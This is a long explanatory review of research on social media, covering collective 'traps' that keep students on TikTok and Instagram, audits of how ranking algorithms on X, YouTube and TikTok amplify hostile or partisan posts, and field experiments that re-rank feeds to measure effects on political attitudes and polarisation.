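Billions of people keep using social media platforms when they could stop, which is usually taken as evidence that they benefit. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tested this reasoning with American college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025). They describe a trap in which people use a product because others do, although they would prefer it not to exist. In a trap, a platform's growth makes life worse for non-users, in addition to the ordinary network effect.

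Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) summarise the experiment for policymakers in *Product market traps in social media*. They asked more than 1,000 students how much money they would need to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. To encourage honest answers, they told students that they would later draw a sum at random and offer it only to those who had asked for that amount or less. A student who needs $55 gains nothing by asking for $80, because she could then miss an offer of $60.

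| Average for current users, four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment they ask to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment they ask when other participants are also asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| What they would pay for all participants on campus to leave, themselves included | $24 | $6 |

The average student user would need to be paid $55 to leave TikTok while others stay, but would pay $24 for everyone to leave together. The student is off TikTok in both cases, so the $79 difference comes entirely from what the others do. For Instagram, the difference is $53.

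Students who did not use the platforms were even keener to be rid of them. When Bursztyn and colleagues included these students, the average amount that people would pay to be rid of the platforms rose to $43 for TikTok and $9 for Instagram. Among users who wished a platform did not exist, the most common reason for staying was fear of missing out, cited by 76 per cent of those on Instagram and 40 per cent of those on TikTok. Only 5 per cent of students wanted to live in a world without Maps, a non-social app used for comparison.

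Students varied widely around the average. Sixty per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users put a negative value on the platform's presence on campus, so a large minority of TikTok users and about half of Instagram users would be worse off if everyone left. The shares were different when students were asked directly whether they would prefer a world without the platform. Only 33 per cent of TikTok users said they would, compared with 57 per cent of Instagram users. The valuations concerned only a month's break on one campus, and some students may have wanted a rest from TikTok without wanting to lose it for good.

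College students also live close together and follow one another's social lives, so they may feel more pressure than older adults do. Bursztyn and colleagues acknowledge this, and disclose that some of them have founded a company, Nomo, that encourages groups to take time away from social media together. The experiment is strong evidence that people can use a platform widely without being glad it exists, but it does not measure polarisation. Students might resent Instagram because they envy their classmates, and people could find it just as hard to leave a platform that had no effect on politics.

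Design can also matter under this account. A company in such a market can attract users by making it worse to stay away. TikTok hides comments from people without an account, and X hides full threads. Bursztyn and his colleagues suspect that feeds and notifications can also favour the posts people would most regret missing. If they are right, ranking helps keep people on the platform even where it does not divide them.

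### A game with two stable outcomes

Robert Akerlof, Richard Holden and DJ Thornton offer a theory of how such traps form in their paper "Bad Networks". UNSW Business School's *Why social media platforms thrive (despite making users worse off)* reports that the paper compares harmful platforms to parties that nobody wants to attend but everyone feels obliged to go to. A small game, much simpler than their model, shows the logic. Each student chooses whether to use a platform, and the numbers measure how well off the choice leaves them.

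| | Everyone else uses it | Everyone else abstains |
|---|---|---|
| You use it | 1 | 1 |
| You abstain | −1 | 2 |

If everyone else uses the platform, a student gets 1 by using it and −1 by abstaining, so the student uses it. If everyone else abstains, the student gets 2 by abstaining and 1 by using it, so the student abstains. Both outcomes are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. Everyone is better off when all abstain, because each student gets 2 instead of 1. But once all are using the platform, a student who leaves on their own drops from 1 to −1, and can get 2 only if the others leave too.

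To see how the worse outcome starts, suppose the value of abstaining falls by 0.03 for each 1 per cent of the others who use the platform. When a third of them have joined, abstaining is worth 1, the same as using it. Beyond that point, everyone else has a reason to join. Akerlof and his colleagues call the people who get a network this far instigators. They join early because they gain visibility and status, and they may be famous influencers or just popular students on one campus. Akerlof and his colleagues call people who dislike the platform resistors. They join later, when staying away becomes worse for them than using it. According to UNSW's *How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (2026), a small number of early adopters is enough to start this process.

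The model links the danger to competition for status. On services such as Dropbox and Slack, where people mostly coordinate their work, comparison with others matters little and the network benefits its users. Public counts of likes and followers make comparison matter more, and users then compete in a way that leaves the group no better off. More intense competition tends to enlarge the network, so a company can profit from encouraging it. Instagram tested hiding public like counts between 2019 and 2021, saying it wanted to make the app less of a competition, but then made hiding them optional.

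Economists usually address harm to others with a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the harm that each additional user causes. This can fail here. When everyone in the example already uses the platform, nobody is left outside for another user to harm, so the tax would be zero. Suppose the government instead charges 1, the amount by which each person is worse off than if everyone had abstained. Using the platform would then be worth 0, but being the only person to leave would still be worth −1, so everyone would stay. Only a charge above 2 would make it worthwhile to be the only one to leave. Once everyone had left, the government could drop the charge, because abstaining would be the better choice as long as the others abstained.

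A moderate tax is more useful before a network has grown. With a tax of 1, a newcomer gains by joining only after two thirds of the others have joined, instead of one third, so a few instigators are less likely to start a rush. Akerlof, Holden and Thornton conclude that once a network is established, a government may need a ban or a tax high enough to eliminate the bad equilibrium.

Bursztyn and his colleagues are more hopeful about a small tax because real users differ, unlike the identical people in the game, who all stay or all leave. On a real campus, the least enthusiastic users could leave first, and each departure would reduce the pressure on the rest to stay. The tax would still hurt people who enjoy the platform and would find fewer friends there. It would probably also need to reach most of a social circle at about the same time. Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s reaches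 a whole age group at once, and UNSW Business School presents it as a way to remove the instigators who would draw their classmates in. Holden says it is not yet clear how effective the policy is.

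## Do ranking algorithms show people more hostility than they would choose?

How much hostility someone sees depends on which accounts they follow, which posts the algorithm picks, and how their own clicks have trained it. A feed full of insults may therefore come from the person's choice to follow hostile accounts rather than from the algorithm. Studies that count shares or likes don't separate these influences. To isolate the algorithm's effect, auditors compare the ranked feed with the posts the same person would have seen in a chronological feed.

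Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) point out in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* that even a careful comparison can mislead. Someone may follow a columnist mainly for his angriest posts but have no way of following only those. An algorithm that picks them out would be giving that reader what she wants, so researchers have to ask readers whether they want the posts the algorithm shows them.

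Economists distinguish between revealed preferences, which they infer from what people do, such as clicking or replying, and stated preferences, which are what people say they want. Engagement-based ranking relies on revealed preferences. Economists usually trust these more, because survey answers may not predict behaviour and may be meant to please the interviewer. But people also stop to look at things they would rather not see.

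### How to calculate amplification

The amplification ratio measures how much more common a kind of post is in the ranked feed:

amplification = (share of ranked feed ÷ share of chronological feed − 1) × 100%

A ratio of zero means the posts are equally common in both feeds, and 100 per cent means they are twice as common in the ranked one. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) used this version of the ratio to audit X. Toxic posts made up 3.9 per cent of X's chronological Following feed and were amplified by 39.2 per cent, so they made up 3.9 × 1.392 = 5.4 per cent of the For You feed. The last two columns below extend this calculation to other kinds of post.

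| Kind of post | Share of Following | Amplification | Share of For You | Change per 100 posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | 5.4% | +1.5 |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | 18.5% | +4.5 |
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | 43.4% | +5.4 |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | 18.4% | +3.5 |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% | 6.1% | −0.4 |

Polarising posts here are those that set social groups against each other in a moral conflict. Toxic posts have the highest ratio in the table but rise by only 1.5 per 100 posts, because they were rare to begin with. Political posts have a much lower ratio but rise by 5.4 per 100. The fall in left-leaning posts is too small to distinguish from chance.

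### Audits of Twitter and X

The ratio comes from *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021), a study by academics and Twitter's own researchers. When Twitter began to rank its home timeline in 2016, it kept a random 1 per cent of users on a chronological one. The study used this group to examine tweets by legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. It measured reach, the number of people who saw at least one tweet from a party, rather than the party's share of the feed.

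In six of the seven countries, ranking increased the reach of the main right-wing party more than that of the main left-wing party. In Canada it raised the Conservatives' reach by 167 per cent and the Liberals' by 43 per cent. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate parties, which counts against the idea that ranking favours extremes.

However, individual right-wing politicians did not gain significantly more than left-wing ones. The two findings are compatible because politicians' audiences can overlap. Suppose two politicians from the same party each reach 100 different people in chronological feeds and 150 in ranked feeds. If their audiences stay separate, the party's reach rises from 200 to 300. If ranking shows both of them to the same 150 people, the party's reach falls to 150, even though each politician still gains 50 people.

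Unlike Huszár and colleagues, Milli and colleagues measured hostility. In February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought Twitter, they collected the first ten tweets in the ranked feed of each of 806 American users, and the ten newest tweets from accounts that user followed. The users rated these tweets in random order. For every tweet, they said whether they wanted Twitter to show them more like it, and for political tweets, they also judged whether the tweet expressed animosity towards its author's opponents.

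*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* found that ranking raised out-group animosity in the tweets shown by 0.24 standard deviations (SD). In the paper's earlier version, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, 46 per cent of political tweets in the ranked feed contained animosity, compared with 38 per cent in the chronological feed. The share expressing anger was 62 per cent in the ranked feed and 52 per cent in the chronological one. Participants said that the ranked tweets made them feel worse about the other side (by 0.17 SD), although this was a reaction to single tweets and may not have lasted.

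Overall, participants said they wanted the tweets selected by Twitter's algorithm slightly more than those in a chronological feed (by 0.06 SD). But they wanted the algorithm's political tweets less than the chronological feed's (by 0.18 SD).

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets, using the ten each participant most wanted to see. It contained less anger and less animosity than Twitter's ranked feed. But almost all of the fall in animosity came from removing attacks on the participant's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. The feed also contained fewer tweets from political opponents, whom Twitter's algorithm had shown more often than the chronological feed did.

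So participants would have chosen less hostility towards themselves and about as much towards their opponents. They had only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, so they may have seen few civil tweets by opponents. They were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, used the same data to find out which accounts ranking made more visible. They matched 188 left-leaning participants with 188 right-leaning ones and counted how many saw each account. Musk's account appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 participants and the ranked feeds of 179. Ranking made the Associated Press, the New York Times and the BBC less visible and tended to make right-leaning accounts more visible, even in Democrats' feeds.

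Efstratiou and colleagues used a language model to label each tweet by whether it stirred up conflict. Accounts that posted more such tweets gained visibility, as did accounts that Musk had replied to or retweeted. On average, the model labelled 30 per cent of right-leaning accounts' tweets as stirring up conflict, compared with 22 per cent for left-leaning accounts and 12 per cent for neutral ones. After controlling for posting style, attention from Musk and verification, the analysis found that right-leaning accounts had no advantage in visibility over neutral ones, though left-leaning accounts were still at a disadvantage. Part of the apparent political bias may therefore be a reward for provocation. However, these are correlations, and provocative accounts may differ from others in ways the study did not measure.

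Morosini and colleagues replaced volunteers with 1,120 new accounts run by the language model GPT-4o. Each account had one of 14 personas based on census data and a survey of political types. From 5 to 28 November 2024, the accounts browsed both of X's feeds and could like each post, follow its author, open the replies or do nothing. The researchers fixed each account's politics in advance, whereas researchers who study real users may infer their politics from behaviour that X's recommendations have already influenced.

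The algorithm amplified toxic posts by 39.2 per cent on average, but the effect differed by political leaning. It was 80.3 per cent for left-leaning personas and undetectable for right-leaning ones. The algorithm amplified right-leaning posts about equally for both groups. The average for toxic posts is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 14 to 70 per cent, and the audit covers new accounts in the weeks around a presidential election. GPT-4o may also react to posts differently from the people it was imitating, and so train the algorithm differently.

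### When an angry reply counts as interest

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared X's ranking with users' stated values. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 American users and measured how much each cared about 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition. A language model identified the values expressed in posts from accounts the participants followed. The researchers then estimated which values made a post more likely to appear in the For You feed.

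They summarised the match as a rank correlation, which is 1 if the algorithm favours values in the same order as the user, 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one reverses the other. The posts available from followed accounts matched users' values moderately well, at 0.302. For the algorithm's choices among those posts, the correlation was −0.229 for Democrats and −0.041 for Republicans. A replication found −0.199 for Democrats and +0.037 for Republicans. The algorithm's choices thus went weakly but consistently against Democrats' values and were almost unrelated to Republicans' values.

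404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) presents Epstein and colleagues' results as a finding about ragebait, but the study did not measure anger. It found that the algorithm disfavoured posts that expressed caring or concern for nature and favoured those that expressed tradition, security and obedience to rules, though a post can praise tradition without attacking anybody.

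Epstein and colleagues propose that people's hostile replies can lead the algorithm to show them more posts they disagree with. People's likes and reposts were consistent with their stated values, but Democrats' replies had a slight negative association with theirs (−0.070). Suppose a Democrat replies to a post only to tell its author that he is wrong. The model then predicts that she will reply to similar posts and ranks them higher, because X gave replies much more weight than likes. She replies to some of those too, so the model shows her even more of them.

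There is little direct evidence for this loop. The recorded engagement consisted of 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 participants, and only about 65 of these (6.8 per cent) were replies. Morosini's accounts never wrote a reply, yet those with left-leaning personas still got many more toxic posts in the ranked feed. Their own angry replies cannot explain this, though X's model may have learned from similar users or from how often the accounts opened replies. Posts expressing Republican values also drew more engagement across the platform, so a model that learns from all users might show more of them to Democrats, even those who never argue.

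Better support for the mechanism comes from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product. He responded to the study by saying that predicted replies had been the largest contributor to ragebait, and that X had known that angry replies led people to see more ragebait. According to 404 Media, he added that X had recently given predicted replies more weight on friends' posts, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. That figure is Bier's own, and he was describing a system he had helped to run.

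The proposed loop could arise without anyone at X wanting to make Democrats angry. The published scoring formula has no term for anger or party. A designer could also give replies a high weight in good faith, as a sign of conversation. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) classes replies as thoughtful engagement because they take more effort than likes. Epstein calls the paper "not a finger-pointing exercise", according to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). But Bier's statement suggests that X knew about the effect, and a company that knows about a harmful side effect bears some responsibility for leaving it in place.

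All of these audits use data from 2024 or earlier. X has since replaced its ranking model and cut the weight on replies, so the ratios may not hold for the current feed.

### YouTube and TikTok

On YouTube, the evidence points more towards users' own demand. Some early audits found that recommendations led from mild political channels to more extreme ones. But *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content* found that most early studies ignored personalisation. Many also used programs that clicked through recommendations at random, so they showed where a viewer could end up rather than where real viewers go.

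Hosseinmardi and colleagues used a better test in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023). Their bots first watched videos from a real person's history so that YouTube could learn the person's tastes. One bot then continued with the videos the person actually watched next, while others only followed recommendations. Because the bots shared a history, the difference in what they watched next comes from the person's own choices. The review by Budak and colleagues reported that the bots following recommendations watched less partisan material than the people did. Panel data on what real viewers of extremist channels watch are consistent with this.

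YouTube's algorithm has also changed over time. *Intelligent Systems, Vulnerable Minds* cites evidence that after about 2019 the algorithm discouraged extreme content in some contexts, so early and late audits could disagree and both be right. Platforms also differ in their political tilt. *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, an audit with 360 bots, found the opposite of the right-leaning tilt that researchers had found on Twitter.

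The YouTube and X results conflict less than they seem to. The YouTube experiments used bots to compare recommendations with what people went on to watch, which is a revealed rather than a stated preference. Someone may watch partisan videos every night and still say they would like to see fewer. The experiments also measured partisan content, which is not necessarily hostile.

TikTok is harder to audit because its main feed depends very little on whom the user follows. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, ran 323 week-long tests. Most of the accounts first played up to 400 videos favouring one party, then played whatever TikTok recommended. Both Democratic and Republican accounts got more videos attacking the other party than supporting their own. Attacks on an account's own party made up 14.2 per cent of the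 partisan videos shown to Democratic accounts and 5.8 per cent of those shown to Republican accounts.

The audit does not establish that TikTok amplifies attacks, because it had no unranked feed as a baseline. If creators make twice as many attacks as supportive videos, a random selection would contain twice as many too. Ibrahim and colleagues simulated feeds driven by public measures such as likes, comments and follower counts, and these skewed Republican much less than the real feeds did. They could not determine whether the rest of the skew came from TikTok's rules, the supply of videos or something else. The training videos also differed, since most Democratic sources were office-holders while Republican sources were more often independent creators.

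*Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (Yan and Wu, 2026) examined the comments under 65 politically neutral election videos. Left-leaning and right-leaning accounts saw almost the same comments, though the order differed substantially on about a quarter of the videos. In a pilot test, watching partisan videos wasn't enough for TikTok to treat an account as partisan, so the accounts also had to search for partisan channels. This suggests that deliberate choices matter on TikTok too, although Ibrahim's accounts got partisan feeds from watching videos alone.

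### Is a chronological feed a neutral comparison?

A chronological feed also has biases. It favours people who post often, since an account that posts forty times a day gets forty times as many places as one that posts once. Efstratiou and colleagues found that the chronological feed also divided participants by party more than the ranked feed did, because people mostly follow accounts that suit them.

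A chronological feed also contains many posts that hardly anyone responds to. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* compared what people were shown with everything published by the accounts they followed, and found that ranking cut the visibility of tweets with no likes by 88 per cent. Some of the measured amplification of anger may therefore reflect a general amplification of posts that get responses. Readers see more anger either way, but a designer would need to know the cause before trying to fix it.

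Other biases make ranking look less harmful than it is. People follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them, and the accounts in Morosini's audit followed users X suggested. Huszár and colleagues expected their figures to be too low because of spillovers from users with ranked feeds. And if Clementson is right that ranking changes what authors write, the added hostility appears in both feeds, so the ratio does not capture it. Suppose ranking has raised the hostile share of all posts from 10 to 14 per cent over several years, and the ranked feed now contains 18 per cent. An audit would report amplification of 29 per cent, although hostile posts are 80 per cent more common in the feed than they were at the start.

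The right baseline also depends on the decision it should inform. X's For You feed, unlike the Following feed, includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so Morosini's ratios measure the full effect of switching between the two. This is useful to someone deciding which feed to read. Epstein and colleagues compared only posts from followed accounts, which better tests how the algorithm selects among those posts.

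On some other platforms, a feed of only followed accounts would be very different from the current one. *The Missing Link* reports that connections such as friends and followed accounts now supply only 7 per cent of the content on Instagram and 17 per cent on Facebook. A chronological feed can also be less hostile but worse in other ways, as the 2020 experiment on Facebook showed.

The most direct way to test whether people see more hostility than they would choose is to compare their feeds with what they say they want. By that test, the case against ranking is strongest for political posts on Twitter in 2023, where ranking raised the number of hostile tweets by about eight in every hundred political ones. The YouTube bot studies and the TikTok audits did not make this comparison. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) let people set how much weight their feeds gave to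 different values, in experiments with 141 and 250 participants, and the resulting feeds differed substantially from those ranked by engagement. But what people choose for themselves can still harm others. If Milli's participants had been given the tweets they said they wanted, they would have seen about as many attacks on their political opponents as Twitter was already showing them.

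## Does changing the feed change political attitudes?

Audits cannot show whether hostile posts change the people who read them. Researchers tested for such a change in the 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram and found none, but they needed Meta's cooperation. Three teams have since run field experiments on American users without any platform's permission. Two of them wrote browser extensions that rearrange a feed before the user sees it. The third paid people to use one of X's two existing feeds.

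### Moving hostile posts up or down

The most direct test is to change how many hostile posts people see and leave the rest of the feed alone. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, with 1,256 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign. For the first three days, a browser extension only recorded what participants saw and how they felt. For the next seven, it altered the For You feed of about half of them.

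The team's preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes how the extension identified hostile posts. Each time X sent a batch of about 35 posts, a small program picked out the political ones. The language model GPT-3.5 then checked these for eight attitudes, including dislike of opponents, support for political violence, and refusal to accept facts that favour the other side. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four.

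Participants joined one of two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. In the first, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, where people could still reach them by scrolling. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that they didn't remove any posts because doing so might have raised concerns about censorship. In the second, with 529 people, the extension added hostile posts that X had recently recommended to other participants with the same politics, so people saw more attacks by their own side.

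Before the changes, participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, about 17 of them hostile. Moving hostile posts down the feed cut the number people saw by 91 per cent, or roughly 15 a day. Adding hostile posts raised the number by 23 per cent, or roughly four a day.

The day after the experiment, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group did, and people who had seen more rated it 2.48 degrees colder. Short surveys inside the feed showed similar shifts, of 3.24 and 2.56 degrees. In those surveys, anger fell by about 5 points and sadness by about 4, on a scale from 0 to 100, among people who saw fewer hostile posts, and both rose by similar amounts among people who saw more. These changes in mood seem to have been brief, since they did not appear in the final survey, which covered the whole week.

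The estimates are imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the warming runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be negligible or twice the estimate. The findings are more credible because two separate groups moved in the directions the researchers had predicted. Three quarters of participants said the extension had not affected their experience of X, so they were unlikely to be giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

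Surprisingly, seeing four extra posts had about as much effect as missing fifteen. The added posts came from the 100 available posts with the highest hostility scores, so they may have been much more hostile than the typical post the other group missed. The similar effect sizes could also be a coincidence, given the wide intervals.

Piccardi and colleagues admitted only Democrats and Republicans whose feeds were at least 5 per cent political, which excluded about a quarter of the people they screened. Two thirds of those who finished were Democrats. Participants used X on a computer. The researchers did not check whether the effect lasted beyond the following day.

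The preprint reports no significant effect on visits to X, time spent there, likes, reposts or replies, and the team concluded that any effect on engagement would be small. The figures support that conclusion only weakly. People who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.15 per cent of posts, compared with 4.96 in the control group, and reposted 0.46 per cent, compared with 0.74. The experiment was too small to rule out a real fall of a sixth in likes, which would matter to a company. The team also found that hostile political posts did not get more engagement than moderate ones, although political posts in general got more than other posts.

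### Turning X's algorithm on and off

Piccardi's extension created feeds that X has never offered. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) instead compared the two feeds that users could choose between in the summer of 2023, the algorithmic For You feed and the chronological Following feed. The survey company YouGov recruited people who used X at least several times a month. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the final survey.

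Before the experiment, 76 per cent of participants had used the algorithmic feed, X's default, and 24 per cent the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of the two feeds, so some switched and others kept the one they had. This let them measure the effect of switching the algorithm on for the 1,206 people who had used the chronological feed, and of switching it off for the 3,759 who had used the algorithmic feed.

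| Political view | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities, such as immigration and crime | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Has anti-Zelensky sentiment (the president of Ukraine) | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

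Switching the algorithm on moved these three views in a conservative direction by 4.7, 5.5 and 7.4 percentage points. An index of all the questions about policy and current events moved by 0.12 SD (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching the algorithm off had no measurable effect on any of the three views. After seven weeks, people who had switched it on held roughly the same views as those who had used it all along.

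Switching the algorithm on or off had no significant effect on affective polarisation or on which party people identified with. An index combining the two moved by 0.004 SD when people switched the algorithm on and 0.002 SD when they switched it off. The algorithm seems to have changed what people thought about Trump's prosecution and the war in Ukraine without making them like the other party any less.

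The algorithmic feed was also better at keeping people on X. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 82.1 per cent of those who switched to the algorithmic feed said they used X at least as much as before, compared with 76.8 per cent of those who stayed. Switching also raised an index of engagement by 0.14 SD. Turning the algorithm off lowered the index by 0.06 SD, a change that could be due to chance.

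Political views changed mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved. Gauthier and colleagues warn, however, that the sample was too small to compare these groups reliably. Most compliance data are self-reported, with 85 per cent of respondents saying they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. The researchers could observe the setting directly for a smaller group, and 89 per cent of them were on their assigned feed.

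### Why switching off did not undo switching on

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people chose to follow. Compared with the chronological feed, the For You feed contained 20 per cent more conservative posts and 27 per cent more posts by political activists, but 58 per cent fewer posts by news organisations. People who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative accounts, particularly those of conservative activists (by 0.18 SD), but no more likely to follow liberal accounts.

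Somebody who follows an activist they discovered through For You will still see the activist's posts after switching to the chronological feed. Most participants who switched the algorithm off had presumably long been following accounts it had recommended. The experiment did not remove those accounts from their feeds, so part of the algorithm's influence remained.

The researchers tested this by looking at the chronological feeds that people would have seen at the end of the experiment. Conservative accounts wrote roughly 24 per cent of the posts in these feeds among people who had switched the algorithm on, compared with 15 per cent among people who had stayed chronological. There had been no such difference before the experiment. But only 599 participants supplied feeds at the end, and the confidence interval for the 9-point difference runs from 2.6 to 15.5 points.

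The people who switched the algorithm on had also originally chosen the chronological feed, and they were slightly older, more educated and more likely to use X for news than those who switched it off. Adjusting for these differences did not change the results. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that this adjustment cannot rule out differences they did not measure, such as a stronger wish for control, which might lead someone both to avoid the algorithm and to react differently to it.

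If the accounts people follow are the explanation, the 2020 Meta experiment on chronological feeds could not have measured the algorithm's full effect, because it only switched the algorithm off. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), a collection of comments by outside experts, Walter Quattrociocchi calls the X and Meta results complementary. He thinks X's algorithm promoted whatever engaged people, which there happened to be conservative content, so the same kind of ranking could favour other politics elsewhere.

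However, lasting follows cannot explain the null result on affective polarisation. Switching X's algorithm on exposed people to new accounts and changed whom they followed, yet their dislike of the other party did not grow.

### Five new rankers on three platforms

Stray and colleagues ran the largest of the three experiments, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, to find out whether a redesigned feed could reduce polarisation. Their extension altered the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of participants between September 2024 and February 2025. It assigned each of 9,386 people to a control group or to one of five rankers:

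- Uprank Bridging moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic did the same and also moved down insults, threats and moral outrage.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that did not fit the usual picture of either party, such as a Democratic politician opposing reparations for slavery.
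- Diverse Approval replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to find valuable.
- Add News inserted posts from 95 reliable news organisations across the political spectrum, up to 15 per cent of the feed.

Taken together, the rankers lowered an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 SD. The index combines the feeling thermometer with questions about how comfortable people are having friends from each party. The thermometer gap narrowed by 1.48 degrees, apparently because people became slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own.

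This evidence is weaker than the size of the experiment suggests. The result for the index is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, but the 1.48-degree result is significant only at the 10 per cent level. The team had also registered ten main outcomes in advance. A strict correction for testing that many would require a p-value below 0.005, and the p-value for the index is about 0.02.

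The table gives the results for each ranker. An asterisk marks those that meet the 5 per cent threshold.

| Ranker | Polarisation index (SD) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
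| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

All five rankers were estimated to reduce polarisation, but the differences between the estimates are too small to show which ranker works best. The ranker that moved toxic posts down had nearly three times the estimated effect of the one that only moved good posts up. Stray and colleagues think moving toxic posts down may be what matters, but they could not statistically distinguish the two effects, and Add News also reduced polarisation without moving anything down.

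Companies might reject a feed that reduces the time people spend on their platforms. Most of the rankers reduced time on Facebook and Reddit and increased it on X, although Diverse Approval reduced it on X. Participants spent only about three minutes a day on X on their computers, so an extra half-minute is a large proportional rise. These results suggest that X's own ranking did not maximise the time people spent there, at least on a computer.

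The paper describes its headline figures for time (−0.37 minutes a day for Facebook, +0.32 for X and −0.20 for Reddit) as averages over all five rankers. But they are almost the same as the figures its supplement gives for the two bridging rankers alone, and the simple average of the table's five results for X is only +0.13. One set of figures is probably mislabelled, so the results for individual rankers are a better guide.

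The rankers had no significant effect on support for political violence, beliefs about the other party's support for it, empathy, well-being or knowledge of the news. Even Add News did not improve people's knowledge. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale, but participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. These were mainly participants with Add News or Challenging Stereotypes, which both added posts from accounts that people had not chosen to follow.

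The team contacted more than 250,000 people, of whom 17,095 installed the extension. Only 9,386 kept it for at least a week and entered the analysis, and 3,739 of those answered the last survey. People with altered feeds were no more likely to stop answering than the control group, so the comparison is probably fair. But the results describe only the minority of people who will keep a research extension on their computer for months.

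By the last survey, in January 2025, participants had been using the new feeds for three to four months, much longer than the seven days in Piccardi's study. The two bridging rankers started in early September and the other three in October, with a later start on Facebook.

The extension worked only in the Chrome browser on a computer. Participants had to do at least 30 per cent of their social media use that way, but they could do the other 70 per cent on a phone, where the ordinary algorithm still chose the posts. The experiment therefore probably underestimates the effect the same rankers would have if they controlled the whole feed.

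It is unclear whether the fall in polarisation depended on X. Among participants who had not used X in the two weeks before their feeds changed, the fall was 0.015 SD and not significant. When Stray and colleagues also included people who had used it for up to five minutes a week, the estimate returned to 0.027 SD. The first group may have been too small to give a reliable estimate.

### Why the experiments disagree about feelings

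Switching between X's two feeds changes many things at once, while Piccardi's extension changed almost nothing except the number of hostile posts. In Gauthier's data, 47 per cent of posts in the chronological feed and 50 per cent in the algorithmic feed were political. A few months earlier, Milli and colleagues had found animosity in 38 per cent of political tweets in the chronological feed and 46 per cent in the algorithmic feed. Together, these imply about 18 hostile political posts per 100 in the chronological feed and 23 in the algorithmic feed.

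Switching the algorithm off would then remove a little under a quarter of the hostile posts, compared with 91 per cent in Piccardi's experiment. If warmth towards the other party rises in proportion to the share of hostile posts removed, the gain would be about half a degree, which Gauthier's experiment could easily have missed. The calculation is rough because the two studies defined hostile posts differently, but it explains how hostile posts could affect feelings even though switching the algorithm off appears to have no effect.

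This explanation works less well for switching the algorithm on. By the same figures, doing so would increase hostile posts by about 30 per cent, more than the 23 per cent that made Piccardi's participants 2.5 degrees colder. Gauthier and colleagues should therefore have found a clear rise in dislike, but they did not. The extra posts in Piccardi's experiment were unusually hostile, so an increase in ordinary hostile posts may have less effect. X's algorithm also showed people more entertainment, which may have partly offset the effect of the hostile posts.

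Differences in measurement also account for some of the disagreement. Gauthier's index combines feelings about the parties with party identity, which rarely changes within seven weeks, so a small change in feelings would be hard to detect. Judging by the p-values, the index could have moved by up to about 0.04 SD without the researchers detecting it. In Stray's sample, 0.04 SD of the thermometer gap is 1.4 degrees, almost as large as the effect Stray and colleagues found.

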